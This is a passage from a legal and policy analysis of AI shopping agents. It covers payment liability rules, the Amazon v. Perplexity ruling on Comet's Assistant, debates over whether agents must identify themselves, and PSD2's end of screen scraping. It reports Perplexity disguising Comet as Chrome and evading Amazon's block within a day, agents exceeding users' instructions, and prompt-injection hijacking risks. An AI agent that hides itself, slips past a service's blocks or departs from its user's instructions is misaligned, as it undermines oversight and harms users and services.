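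AP2 also lets an agent provider on a trusted list sign a mandate in the user's place. Such a mandate proves that ErrandPal vouched for Dana's approval, which is weaker evidence than Dana's own signature when ErrandPal may be at fault.

In a dispute, the bank might have to collect records from several places. The shop and the agent can supply the Checkout Mandate, which identifies the lamp, while the payment companies have the Payment Mandate. AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep these records or how a bank should use them. According to PayPal, one immediate benefit for banks is that the Payment Mandate can show them that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

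#### The Agentic Commerce Protocol

OpenAI and Stripe's protocol sends the shop the order as structured data, along with a Shared Payment Token. FBT Gibbons explains that the token works only for a particular merchant and cart total and that the AI model never sees the card details. If ErrandPal sent such a token for $54, nobody could use it to charge $540 or pay another shop. The shop can keep the token and order data as evidence of what the agent bought, but the token does not record why the agent chose that lamp.

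OpenAI closed Instant Checkout in March 2026 and moved to checkouts run by merchants. On 13 November it launched ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, initially for US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro with eligible cards. Chargeflow reports that users approve each purchase with a biometric check such as Face ID. The approval covers the merchant, items, amount and delivery details, and the wallet asks again if a key detail changes.

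### When the law treats a payment as unauthorised

In the United States, Dana's rights depend on whether she used a debit or a credit card. Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers. A transfer is generally unauthorised if someone other than the consumer makes it without actual authority. However, it does not count as unauthorised if the consumer gave that person the means of access, such as a card or a code, unless the consumer has told the bank that the person no longer has permission. So if Dana has cut off ErrandPal, she would be sensible to tell her bank as well as the shop.

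FBT Gibbons applies the rule to an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price. The customer gave the agent access, so the payment may count as authorised even though the customer never wanted that filter. The exclusion refers to a "person", so it isn't clear how it applies to software. A bank could argue that the person is the company that operates the agent, but Chargeflow notes that regulators have not yet applied the definition to AI agents.

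Under Regulation Z, use of a credit card is unauthorised if the user has no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder gets no benefit from it. Apparent authority depends on whether the cardholder's conduct reasonably led others to believe that the user could act for them. Giving an agent access to a logged-in account with a stored card might create apparent authority. But a shop that doesn't know an agent is present can hardly argue that it relied on that authority.

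Credit card holders can also dispute billing errors, including goods that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. This may not help Dana, because the shop delivered the lamp listed in the order.

The EU and the UK require strong customer authentication for many online payments. The customer must prove their identity in two different ways, such as with a registered phone and a fingerprint, and their approval applies to a particular amount and recipient. In *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing*, Coyle (2026) explains that under UK rules the customer usually gives consent at this step, even if an AI system chose the goods and filled the basket. If Dana approves $54 with her fingerprint without noticing that the lamp is not dimmable, she is ordinarily bound. If the law required the check and nobody carried it out, the bank generally has to refund her.

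Cases are harder when the customer has given someone else the means to approve payments. Coyle reports that the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service has found that giving someone unrestricted access to a card and PIN may make their payments authorised. The Ombudsman also often upholds complaints when the pattern of payments suggests fraud. UK rules also entitle some people to reimbursement when fraudsters trick them into sending a bank transfer, but these rules are written for cases where the fraudster deceives a person. If a fraudster deceives Dana's agent instead, neither the bank nor Dana can be sure that the rules apply.

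All these protections depend on how the agent pays. Coinbase's x402 protocol lets an agent pay a website directly in stablecoins, digital currencies that aim to hold a fixed value. FBT Gibbons notes that these payments settle immediately and have no chargeback process. The stablecoin's issuer may be able to freeze funds, but it usually does so when a court or the police request it, not when a customer receives the wrong item.

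### What card networks and regulators have decided

Visa has gone furthest in writing rules for agents. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's new framework to 18 April. Chargeflow reports that the October edition of Visa's rules makes cardholders responsible for any action by a registered agent provider, as if they had made the payment themselves. The same rules require the provider to check the cardholder's identity, buy only within the cardholder's criteria, and keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days.

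If a registered agent ignores Dana's instruction to buy a dimmable lamp, it has broken Visa's rules, yet Dana is still responsible for "any" action it takes. Visa can remove the provider from its programme, but it has not said how an issuing bank should weigh the broken instruction in a dispute. Network rules also can't take away Dana's legal rights. And they would not cover ErrandPal in the earlier example, which used a stored card in Dana's browser without registering with Visa.

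In April 2026, American Express announced that it would cover eligible cardholders for mistakes by registered agents if the cardholder had approved the agent and the agent had sent a signed record of what the cardholder wanted. It did not say whether merchants would bear any of the cost. American Express issues many of its own cards and runs its own network, so it can make such a promise more easily than Visa or Mastercard, which would need the cooperation of thousands of banks.

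Mastercard's public processing rules did not mention agents when FBT Gibbons reviewed them in spring 2026. The company handles agents through programmes such as Agent Pay. According to TinyFish, neither Visa nor Mastercard has published a reason code for agent purchases. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, released a draft framework for agents in September. The draft includes a shared record of what the consumer approved but doesn't cover disputes or liability.

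As of November 2026, Chargeflow knew of no government that had passed a law on who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing. That month, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would let consumers choose to confirm every contract an agent makes, only those that meet set conditions such as a maximum price, or none. Agent providers would also have to disclose conflicts of interest with merchants. The proposal does not settle who bears the cost of a chargeback, and the European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text.

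The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, makes producers liable for defective software, including AI. But Coyle explains that it does not cover purely financial losses, such as $54 spent on the wrong lamp. In the UK, Dana might argue that ErrandPal performed its service badly, and the usual remedies would be for ErrandPal to repeat the service or reduce the price. If ErrandPal is free or costs a few pounds a month, a price reduction would not pay for a wrongly booked holiday.

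There is a good case for making the operator pay, because it controls how the agent interprets instructions and often has the only record of them, while the shop may not know that an agent took part. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) adds that a customer who asks for a refundable beachfront room for four may reasonably expect a confirmed booking to include all of that. At an industry conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

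Operators can reply that some instructions are vague and that some customers will blame the agent for a choice they merely regret. A record of the original request would help separate those cases from real mistakes. For now, operators can largely set their own terms. Under its terms for ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI may share purchase records but does not decide or fund refunds or chargebacks unless the law requires it.

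## Whether a service may legally exclude an agent its customer has chosen

The lamp shop could avoid disputes over agents' purchases by keeping ErrandPal out. But Dana may want to use the agent there, and its operator may refuse to withdraw it. Amazon v. Perplexity is the leading US case on whether a court will then help the service exclude the agent. It concerns Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity that runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant.

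### From a warning to a lawsuit

In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba (2025) traces the dispute to November 2024, when Perplexity was ordering goods for customers through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself. Kaba says Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of the store until the companies reached an agreement.

Comet, released in 2025, worked in customers' own accounts instead. In early August, Amazon told Perplexity's chief business officer, Dmitry Shevelenko, that agents had to identify themselves. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's claim that Shevelenko denied Comet was "agentic". On 19 August, Amazon set up a technical barrier against Comet. Amazon says that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded it.

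Much of the argument was about the user-agent string, which identified Comet as Google Chrome. Amazon wanted Perplexity to use a string that showed when a customer had turned on the Assistant, so that Amazon could block the agent, but Perplexity declined. The companies still dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon's first successful block.

Amazon complained twice more in September, sent Kaba's letter on 31 October, and sued on 4 November. Perplexity replied that customers' login details stayed on their own devices and never reached its servers, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025).

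Amazon sued under two laws against computer hacking. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) dates from 1984 and is mainly a criminal law, but it also lets victims sue. Amazon had to show that Perplexity:

1. intentionally accessed a computer
2. did so without permission, or went beyond the permission it had
3. obtained information as a result
4. obtained it from a "protected computer", a category that includes computers used in interstate commerce
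5. caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

The second law, California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA), also covers someone who knowingly causes a computer to be accessed without permission.

### The injunction and the appeal

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a court order that applies until the case is decided. She considered it a close call. In her view, Perplexity had customers' permission to enter their accounts but also needed Amazon's, which it did not have. She also found that Amazon had spent well over $5,000 on staff time to detect and block Comet.

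The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the password-protected parts of Amazon's store. It also required Perplexity to destroy the data it had obtained there and certify that it had complied, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. Perplexity appealed the next day to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and the court suspended the order during the appeal.

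On 4 August, a three-judge panel vacated (cancelled) the injunction and sent the case back to Chesney. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

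### Why the court held that the user accessed Amazon

The panel decided the appeal on the first item in the list, whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers. The answer depended on how Comet works. If Dana asked the Assistant to find a lamp on Amazon, it would send screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receive instructions back. But as with other local agents, every request to Amazon would come from the browser on Dana's laptop. The panel relied for this point on EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity.

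In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), Judge Milan Smith explained for the panel that the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or an organisation. The Assistant is neither, so it counts as a tool under the law. Smith took the meaning of "access" from *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 case about a police officer who misused a licence-plate database. In that case, the Supreme Court described access as entering a computer system or a part of it, such as a file or database.

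Smith concluded that Perplexity had not used the Assistant as a tool to enter Amazon's computers, because the user was the one entering, with the Assistant's help. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but those activities "by themselves" did not amount to entering Amazon's servers.

The panel's most debatable step was to give more weight to which computer contacted Amazon than to which one made the choices. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at checkout. Amazon replied that Safari doesn't decide what to do next, whereas Perplexity's servers direct the Assistant. Dana may have asked only for a lamp, while the servers chose the product and every click. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's analysis, treats the lack of direct contact between the two companies' servers as central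 to the result.

Smith found further support in the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. The rule applied to Amazon's civil suit because the CFAA's words have the same meaning in civil and criminal cases. Under Amazon's reading, prosecutors might have been able to charge customers with helping Perplexity gain unlawful access. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had warned that this reading would discourage journalists and researchers from using automated tools, according to the Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026).

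The panel rejected the California claim for the same reason. This part of the ruling is less convincing, because the CDAFA's definition of access includes causing input to a computer, and Perplexity's servers arguably do that when they determine what the Assistant clicks. Smith acknowledged that the definition might be broader than the federal one, but held that the user was still the person responsible for the access.

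### How the court distinguished two Facebook cases

Amazon relied heavily on Facebook v. Power Ventures, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power ran a website that combined people's contacts from several social networks. As part of a promotion, it caused messages to be sent through Facebook to its users' friends, and it continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held Power liable even though its users had agreed to take part. The cases seem similar because Amazon had also told Perplexity to stop.

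Smith answered that the earlier court had assumed Power accessed Facebook's computers and had mainly discussed whether it had permission. He conceded that the earlier decision had implied that Power entered Facebook's servers. The distinction is therefore fairly weak, but it left Power Ventures as precedent for cases where access is clear.

Perplexity's preferred case was Meta v. BrandTotal, a 2022 decision by a federal trial court in California. BrandTotal's browser extension copied data that Facebook had already sent to its users as they browsed. The court found that this did not violate the CFAA, because the extension did not itself contact Facebook's servers. Smith did not consider the case a perfect match either, since the Assistant does more than copy what its user sees.

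In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, a technology law blog post, McCarthy (2026) welcomes the ruling as a better precedent than Chesney's order. He notes that it does not overturn Power Ventures, though some people had hoped it would, and that Perplexity may still face other claims. EFF called the result correct on both the law and the technology.

### What the ruling leaves open

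The panel was reviewing a temporary order, so it decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. Its decision covered only the meaning of "access" and the Assistant's use of Amazon's store. It did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including under tort law, which covers wrongs such as interfering with someone's property or contracts.

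The panel also did not decide whether Perplexity had permission, a question that arises only if Perplexity accessed Amazon's computers. Presenting Comet as Chrome and evading Amazon's barrier might matter a great deal to that question.

In a footnote, Smith added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for customers. The ruling therefore gives Perplexity no right to use the store. The panel considered only two statutes and one agent, so Rijo (2026) goes too far in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* by concluding that retailers and publishers face agent traffic "no statute lets them bar". Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) stresses that agents with more autonomy, or more direct contact with a website's servers, could still lead to liability.

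### Whether a cloud agent would fare differently

A cloud agent has that direct contact because its browser runs on the operator's servers. If ErrandPal worked this way, its operator could not rely on the fact that helped Perplexity most. The word "whoever" in the CFAA can cover the operator, since it is a company. If the shop had also told the operator to stay out, the case would look much more like Power Ventures.

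The operator could still argue that Dana was the one using the browser and that it had merely rented her a computer. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's post, draws a comparison with the Cablevision case, in which a company recorded television programmes on its own equipment for customers. The court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. Cablevision was a copyright case, so it does not settle what "access" means under the CFAA. The operator could also repeat the lenity argument, since Dana's risk of prosecution would be much the same wherever the browser ran.

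Goldman expects courts to look more closely at what each agent's provider does. At some "undefined and currently invisible line", the provider would become the one legally responsible for the access. This could make lawsuits expensive and their results inconsistent. Google's Gemini Spark, which may move from the user's Chrome to a remote browser during a task, might cross that line without the user noticing.

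The location of Perplexity's activity is again at issue in Amazon's case. Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September 2026, the day after it began blocking Meta's Muse. Constantin reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit with a statement inconsistent with its own servers' activity. The panel had understood that those servers never contacted Amazon's directly. If Amazon could prove that they did, it could argue that the August ruling rested on the wrong facts. No ruling on the allegation had been reported by early December.

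Local agents are harder for a service to detect than cloud agents, and in the western states their operators now have a stronger defence under the CFAA. An API agent's operator has much weaker grounds for disputing access if its own servers call the API with a credential the service issued to it.

### Contract, tort and technical blocking

The amended complaint relies more on contract law than on hacking law. Amazon's clearest contracts are with its customers. It could block a customer's agent or restrict the account. It could also sue the customer, but it would struggle to show much loss from one agent's purchase of a lamp, and suing customers would hurt its business.

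The ruling may also expose customers to legal claims. If Dana is the person accessing Amazon, Dana may be doing so without permission, and Goldman asks whether Amazon could bring hacking claims against users. Smith thought it unlikely that Congress meant to make users criminals on these facts, but he did not rule on a claim against a user.

A service can claim breach of contract against an agent's operator only if the two have a contract. In 2024, Perplexity was running Amazon accounts itself, and Kaba's letter accuses it of breaking the terms for Prime, Amazon's membership programme. With Comet, the accounts belong to customers, so although Amazon says Perplexity has breached the Conditions of Use, it may have to prove that Perplexity itself agreed to them. An API provider usually avoids this problem by making the operator accept its terms before issuing a credential.

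Tort law may let a service sue an agent's operator even if they have no contract. The service could claim that the operator knowingly induced customers to break their contracts. Amazon's repeated warnings would help to show that Perplexity knew about the terms, though Amazon would still have to prove the breach and the harm it caused. Another possible claim is trespass to chattels, or interference with someone's movable property, such as a server. In California, a website owner making this claim generally has to show that the defendant's conduct damaged or impaired its computers, or threatened to. That would be hard to show if an agent clicks no faster than a person, but easier if thousands of agents overloaded the site.

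An older case suggests that such claims can succeed. In 2007, Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, which supplied software that ticket brokers used to buy scarce tickets. The facts remain unclear, but as Goldman understands them, the brokers ran the software while RMG passed their requests through its own network addresses to avoid blocks. He wonders whether the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would now limit Ticketmaster to suing the brokers, or whether Amazon could likewise beat Perplexity on other grounds. Because RMG relayed requests, it is more like the operator of a cloud agent than like Perplexity as the panel described it.

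Even with a good contract or tort claim, Amazon would need stronger evidence of irreparable harm to get another preliminary injunction, though it could still seek damages at trial. The panel found its earlier evidence weak. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might miss the best price or delivery option, but Smith doubted that this would do much damage to customers' goodwill, since they had chosen to use the Assistant. Amazon's expert had also described security risks, but only one of them involved a shopping site, and it wasn't Amazon.

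A service can block an agent technically without suing, and the ruling does not forbid this. Amazon has blocked Muse, and TechSpot reports that Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents. But a block works only while the service can recognise the agent. Amazon says Perplexity got Comet back into the store less than a day after Amazon blocked it in August 2025. If the operator of a local agent gets around a block in this way, the Ninth Circuit's reading of the CFAA will make it harder for the service to recover the cost of investigating and rebuilding the block.

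Goldman sees no easy answer. If websites could easily turn their preferences into legal barriers, people might break the law unknowingly, because few check whether they have permission to visit each site. But Amazon had clearly said it did not want Perplexity's agent in its store, and services need some legal power to keep out hostile traffic.

### How the question looks in Europe

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning depends closely on the wording of US law, so courts elsewhere could decide differently. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. A prosecutor could argue that an operator does this by instructing the browser on Dana's laptop, even if the operator's servers never contact the shop. The operator could reply that Dana was entitled to open her own account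 and had asked for its help.

The closest precedent in the European Union is a contract case, Ryanair v PR Aviation (2015). PR Aviation ran a flight comparison site and used software to collect data from Ryanair's website, although Ryanair's terms banned this. The EU's Court of Justice held that the Database Directive does not stop a company from restricting the use of its data by contract when neither copyright nor the special EU database right protects that data. National law decides whether the contract is valid. However, PR Aviation collected the data for its own business, while Dana's agent would be using an account that the shop had opened for her.

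## The dispute over whether agents must identify themselves

Much of Amazon's conflict with Perplexity was about a label that would show when Comet's Assistant was acting. Even if the courts settle what counts as hacking, services and agent operators will still disagree about whether such a label should be required.

### What a service could do with a label

Suppose ErrandPal's agents often order lamps with the wrong plug. If the agents identify themselves, the lamp shop can find those orders and tell the operator about the fault. Until the operator fixes it, the shop can ask for an extra confirmation whenever an ErrandPal agent buys a lamp. If the agents don't identify themselves, the shop might notice only that returns have gone up.

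Amazon argues similarly. In his letter to Perplexity, Kaba writes that transparency lets a service monitor agents, restrict harmful behaviour and talk to the companies responsible. He complains, for example, that Comet doesn't offer the option of adding a product to an existing delivery, which can save time and packages. He also cites reports that attackers could hijack Comet with prompt injections. Perplexity replied in its appeal that Amazon had no evidence that any customer had complained about the Assistant, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026).

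Labelling an agent is also technically easy. Amazon's own "Buy for Me" agent identifies itself on other companies' websites, as the publishers' association DCN pointed out in a brief supporting Amazon (PPC Land's *Why major publishers are backing Amazon against Perplexity's AI spoofing*). Another publishers' group, the News/Media Alliance, argues that customers cannot "pass along" their access to a company the website has expressly refused.

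Amazon compared Comet, and later Muse, to food delivery apps. It gave online travel agencies as another example of companies that accept a business's refusal to deal with them. The comparison fits Perplexity's 2024 service, which bought goods through accounts that Perplexity ran. It fits Comet less well, because a Comet user buys directly from Amazon with their own account and on their own computer. Travel agencies have also not always accepted refusal. EFF's brief cites a US lawsuit in which the airline Ryanair tried to use hacking law against Booking.com.

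### The agent as its user's tool

Perplexity's main answer is that Comet is a browser and that no law requires a browser to send a particular user-agent string. In its brief, Perplexity says that Edge, Brave and Opera send much the same string as Chrome. It also argues that Amazon wanted Comet to send a different string so that Amazon could block the Assistant and make customers look at ads. As evidence, it cites internal complaints at Amazon that advertisers don't pay to show ads to "automated agents". MediaPost's *Perplexity Battles Amazon Over Shopping Agent Ban* quotes Perplexity as saying that Amazon's legal theory "threatens competition and consumer choice".

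Eric Rescorla, a former Mozilla engineer who writes Educated Guesswork, treats the dispute as part of an older conflict over who controls what people see on the web. Site owners want browsers to display pages as designed, while users may want to translate them, enlarge the text or remove the ads. Rescorla sides with users and notes that the web's design principles put users' needs first. He argues that if a site can require agents to identify themselves so that it can block them, it could do the same to browsers with built-in ad blockers. He also objects to holding a browser's maker responsible when a customer chooses to use it in violation of a site's terms.

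EFF adds that if websites could use hacking law to veto software, they could forbid password managers and screen readers. Mozilla's *Anti-hacking laws should not be used to lock up the open internet* makes a similar argument, though it accepts that agents raise difficult policy questions. Jake Karr of the Knight First Amendment Institute called the August ruling for Perplexity "a win for user control" and for independent journalism and research.

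These three organisations opposed the use of hacking law, but their arguments don't rule out a narrower duty to identify agents. Mozilla is helping to design credentials that agents could present.

The comparison with a browser also has limits. An ad blocker changes what Dana sees, but an agent can spend her money or redirect her parcel, so the shop has a stronger reason to know that an agent is acting. Rescorla himself points out that an operator could send the browser instructions unrelated to what the user asked for. The resulting web requests would still come from the user's computer, but the user would not be directing them.

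The strongest case for letting agents go unlabelled comes from people who investigate online services. In 2016, ProPublica's journalists used software that posed as an ordinary Amazon customer and found that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many shoppers. If the software had identified itself, Amazon could have shown it different results. Researchers used automated browsers to test for discrimination on Airbnb and found that hosts accepted guests with distinctively African American names 16% less often than otherwise identical guests with distinctively white names.

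The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), co-written with the Knight Institute, cites a survey of 167 researchers that found they had cancelled, delayed or changed more than 100 studies of the social network X. More than half of those interviewed feared X would sue them. A duty to label agents could exempt research, but someone would have to decide who counts as a researcher.

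### Why an honest operator can lose

Operators also have a commercial reason to hide their agents. Suppose an operator earns $1 for each errand its agent completes at a shop and nothing for an errand the shop blocks. Let *a* be the share of identified agents' errands that the shop allows, *q* the share of hidden agents' errands that it detects and blocks, and *P* the operator's penalty in dollars for each errand detected. The operator's average earnings per errand are:

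- with a label: *a*
- without a label: (1 − *q*) − *qP*

If the shop blocks every identified agent, detects 30% of hidden ones and cannot impose a penalty, the operator that identifies its agent earns nothing and the one that hides its agent earns 70 cents. Customers will also tend to switch from an agent that fails to one that works. Cloudflare's free bot protection may have created this problem for Manus, the only agent it fully blocked in the test described earlier.

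The table shows how the choice changes under other assumptions. All the figures are illustrative.

| Situation | Identified errands allowed | Hidden errands detected | Penalty | Earnings with a label | Earnings without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop blocks all identified agents | 0% | 30% | $0 | $0 | $0.70 |
| Only detection improves | 0% | 90% | $0 | $0 | $0.10 |
| The shop guarantees access | 95% | 30% | $0 | $0.95 | $0.70 |
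| The shop admits some agents and detects more | 60% | 50% | $0 | $0.60 | $0.50 |
| The law penalises hidden agents | 0% | 30% | $3 | $0 | −$0.20 |

Better detection alone can't make a label profitable while the shop blocks every labeled agent. Even if the shop caught every hidden agent, both operators would earn nothing. The shop would also have to avoid mistaking people for agents, which is difficult. Guaranteed access makes a label profitable with the shop's current detection, as long as the shop allows more than 70% of identified errands.

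A legal penalty of more than $2.33 per detected errand would make hiding unprofitable, because the operator would lose more on the 30% of errands detected than it earned on the other 70%. But the honest operator would still earn nothing, and Dana could not use any agent at the shop. Requiring operators to identify their agents therefore works better if services must also admit identified agents that meet published conditions. Services could reasonably object that some agents cost them more than they bring in, for example by skipping the ads that pay for low prices. The law could let services charge for access, though a high enough charge would have the same effect as a ban.

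The model leaves out reputation and the cost of lawsuits. These may explain why some large companies sign their agents' requests anyway. So far, signing some of Muse's requests has not been enough to get Meta's agent back into Amazon's store.

### A proposed duty on operators

US lawmakers are increasingly interested in making web crawlers more transparent, according to *Web Scraping Digest* (Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg, 2026). Representatives Laurel Lee, Valerie Foushee and Gus Bilirakis introduced the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act in the House on 23 July 2026. Lee said website operators are often "left in the dark" about who is using their systems. The bill would let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, seek civil penalties (Ripon Advance, *Lee’s bipartisan bill would create transparency standards to help thwart stealth bots*, 2026).

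The sponsors mostly describe companies that copy websites' content, but the wording is much broader. Brown (2026), in *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping*, explains that a "bot" includes software that "otherwise accesses" a website. The bill would ban two things:

- using a stealth bot in a way that is reasonably likely to damage or burden a website's technical or commercial operation
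- intentionally making a bot look like a human user in connection with a generative AI service

A shopping agent that skips ads might burden a shop's commercial operation even if it clicks no faster than a person. Brown also notes that journalists, security researchers and lawyers gathering evidence can have good reasons to keep their tools anonymous. As of 23 September, the bill's last recorded action was its referral to a House committee. Its prohibitions apply to the people who deploy bots, so in the model it would raise *P* without raising *a*.

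### When the service competes with the agent

A service that can recognise agents can favour its own. Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus had more than 300 million users in 2025, according to PPC Land, and contributed nearly $12 billion in additional annualised sales. EFF says that Rufus covered only products sold on Amazon, whereas Comet can compare prices across shops. Perplexity's brief says that Amazon's "Buy for Me" had listed Perplexity's merchandise without its consent.

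Amazon's security concerns may still be sincere, since a company can have both security and commercial reasons. A fairer test is whether a service applies the same conditions to its own agents and to rival agents, and admits rivals that meet them.

In an earlier case, Meta threatened legal action against New York University's Ad Observatory, a research project whose volunteers used a browser extension to share the political ads they saw on Facebook. Meta said that a privacy settlement with the FTC required it to act. The FTC replied that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

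Consumers can pay much more when services block comparison tools. EFF cites an estimate that airlines' resistance to fare comparison sites raised some prices by more than 20% and cost US travellers $7.3 billion a year. The estimate comes from a 2021 law article and concerns older websites, so it is only a rough guide to what blocking AI agents might cost.

### How API limits push agents to the screen

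A service can also restrict competitors through its API. In May 2025, Slack, Salesforce's workplace messaging service, tightened the limits on two API functions that outside apps use to read conversations. Commercial apps outside Slack's approved marketplace could make only one request per minute, each returning at most 15 messages. At that rate, reading a channel with 100,000 messages takes more than four and a half days. Apps that companies built for their own use kept much higher limits.

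Slack said the changes would protect customers' data. Glean, whose workplace search tool competes with Slack's AI search, told its customers that the changes would make it harder to use their data with the AI product they had chosen. Both arguments had merit. The theft of Drift's tokens three months later showed how quickly a thief can copy companies' data through an API, but the limits also weakened a competitor.

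Amazon offers an API to affiliates, who earn commission by sending it customers, but its terms forbid apps that "emulate Amazon’s own shopping app functionality". Rescorla knows of no alternative storefront that lets people buy from Amazon. An agentic browser gets around Amazon's restriction because, as he puts it, "the Web interface becomes the API".

A high API price can have the same effect as a ban. Suppose an errand costs ErrandPal 2 cents through an API and 5 cents through the screen, where the AI model reads more pages and makes more mistakes. ErrandPal will use the API. If the service raises the API's price to 20 cents, ErrandPal can save 15 cents per errand by switching to the screen. The service then collects no API fee and loses the separate credential that let it identify, limit and cut off the agent.

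The same could happen with Slack's limits. If an employer's search tool can no longer read enough messages through the API, the employer could have an agent scroll through the messages in an employee's logged-in browser. That would break the terms of many services, but it would be harder to detect than an app making too many API requests. A service that wants agents to use its API therefore has to keep the API useful and reasonably cheap, including for competitors.

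### What a signature reveals about the user

An agent's signature also reveals information about its user, especially when few people use that agent. Suppose the lamp shop has 10 million visitors a month and 5,000 of them use ErrandPal. When an ErrandPal agent visits without logging in, its signature narrows the possible users from 10 million to 5,000. If the agent also enters a postcode that one in 1,000 visitors shares, only about five people are likely to fit. If 5 million visitors used the agent, the same postcode would leave about 5,000.

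The shop could also treat those customers differently. It might offer a discount to customers whose agents compare prices and charge more to those whose agents usually buy the first result. Anonymous credentials could reduce this risk, but with some loss of accountability.

### Who approves agents

A site that requires identification still has to decide which identities to trust, and many sites will leave that decision to companies that keep lists of agents, such as Cloudflare, Visa and Mastercard. Cloudflare says in *Building an open Agentic Internet* that it already gives agents a place to run and now wants to provide the tools that agents and site owners use to cooperate. It would then sell services to agents' operators while helping websites decide which agents to admit.

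A shared registry can help small operators, because applying once is easier than making a separate agreement with every shop. But a new agent may struggle to reach the minimum traffic required for Cloudflare's list if sites block it for not being on the list.

Large operators have more bargaining power than small ones. Publishers admit Google's search crawler, which identifies itself, because they depend on Google for readers. Cloudflare itself complains that publishers can't realistically block the crawler, even though Google also uses the pages it collects for AI answers that send them few visitors. A shop might likewise admit an identified agent from Google or Meta, which could bring it many customers, and block ErrandPal. A law that required only identification would then hurt ErrandPal much more than its largest competitors.

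Rescorla worries about a stricter kind of gatekeeping called attestation, in which a device or browser proves to a site what software it is running. This could make a local agent much harder to hide. But it would also let sites turn away people with unusual or modified browsers, even if they aren't using an agent.

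## What banking learned from replacing screen scraping with APIs

Banks had a similar dispute before AI agents existed. Budgeting apps wanted to show people all their accounts in one place, and payment companies wanted to start transfers from a customer's bank account. Both often logged in to the bank's website as the customer, a practice called screen scraping.

### What a bank could see of a scraper

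Suppose Dana gives her online banking username and password to a budgeting app, PennyPlan. Every night, PennyPlan's server logs in, opens each account's page and copies the figures. The bank's log records each visit as a valid login by Dana. EUbusiness' *Payment Services Directive (PSD2)* (2017), a set of questions and answers from the European Commission, explains that scrapers could reach customers' data this way without identifying themselves to the bank.

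The bank might still notice one server logging in to thousands of accounts, so a scraper was easier to spot than a local agent on a home connection. But the server's address did not show what Dana had agreed to, or whether a thief was logging in with a list of stolen passwords.

The password also gave a budgeting app access to far more than it needed. Agence Europe noted during the 2017 European debate that scraping exposed a customer's savings, insurance policies and loans. Dana could cut PennyPlan off by changing her password, but that would also cut off any other app that had the old one. If the bank blocked PennyPlan's servers, it would upset every customer who relied on the app.

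Banks wanted screen scraping banned. Their European trade group, EBF (2017), told the European Commission that it put clients' privacy, cybersecurity and innovation at risk. Fintechs (financial technology companies) objected to both the ban and the term "screen scraping". Electronic Payments International's *EBA screen scraping will hurt European fintech*, which took their side, preferred "permitted automated direct access" because the customer had agreed to it.

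They also worried that if APIs replaced the banks' websites, the banks, which often competed with them, could leave out details they needed. A contributor to Finextra's *EBA rejects Commission amendments on screen scraping under PSD2* explained that payment companies read a customer's overdraft allowance and earlier declined transactions before starting a transfer. This let them judge whether the money would arrive, so that a shop could ship the goods at once.

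### Europe's licensed third parties

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) took effect in January 2018 and gave these companies legal status. Account information providers, such as PennyPlan, read accounts, while payment initiation providers start payments. Both need authorisation from a national regulator and the customer's consent.

The directive left the technical details to later rules, which the European Banking Authority (EBA) drafted. Its chair, Andrea Enria, said that third parties would no longer be allowed to enter accounts without identifying themselves, according to Pinsent Masons' *Screen scraping to be prohibited under PSD2*. The Commission worried about API failures, and in May 2017 it proposed to permit scraping whenever a bank's API was down for more than 30 seconds. The compromise it adopted that November let third parties fall back on the bank's website but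 required them to identify themselves there too.

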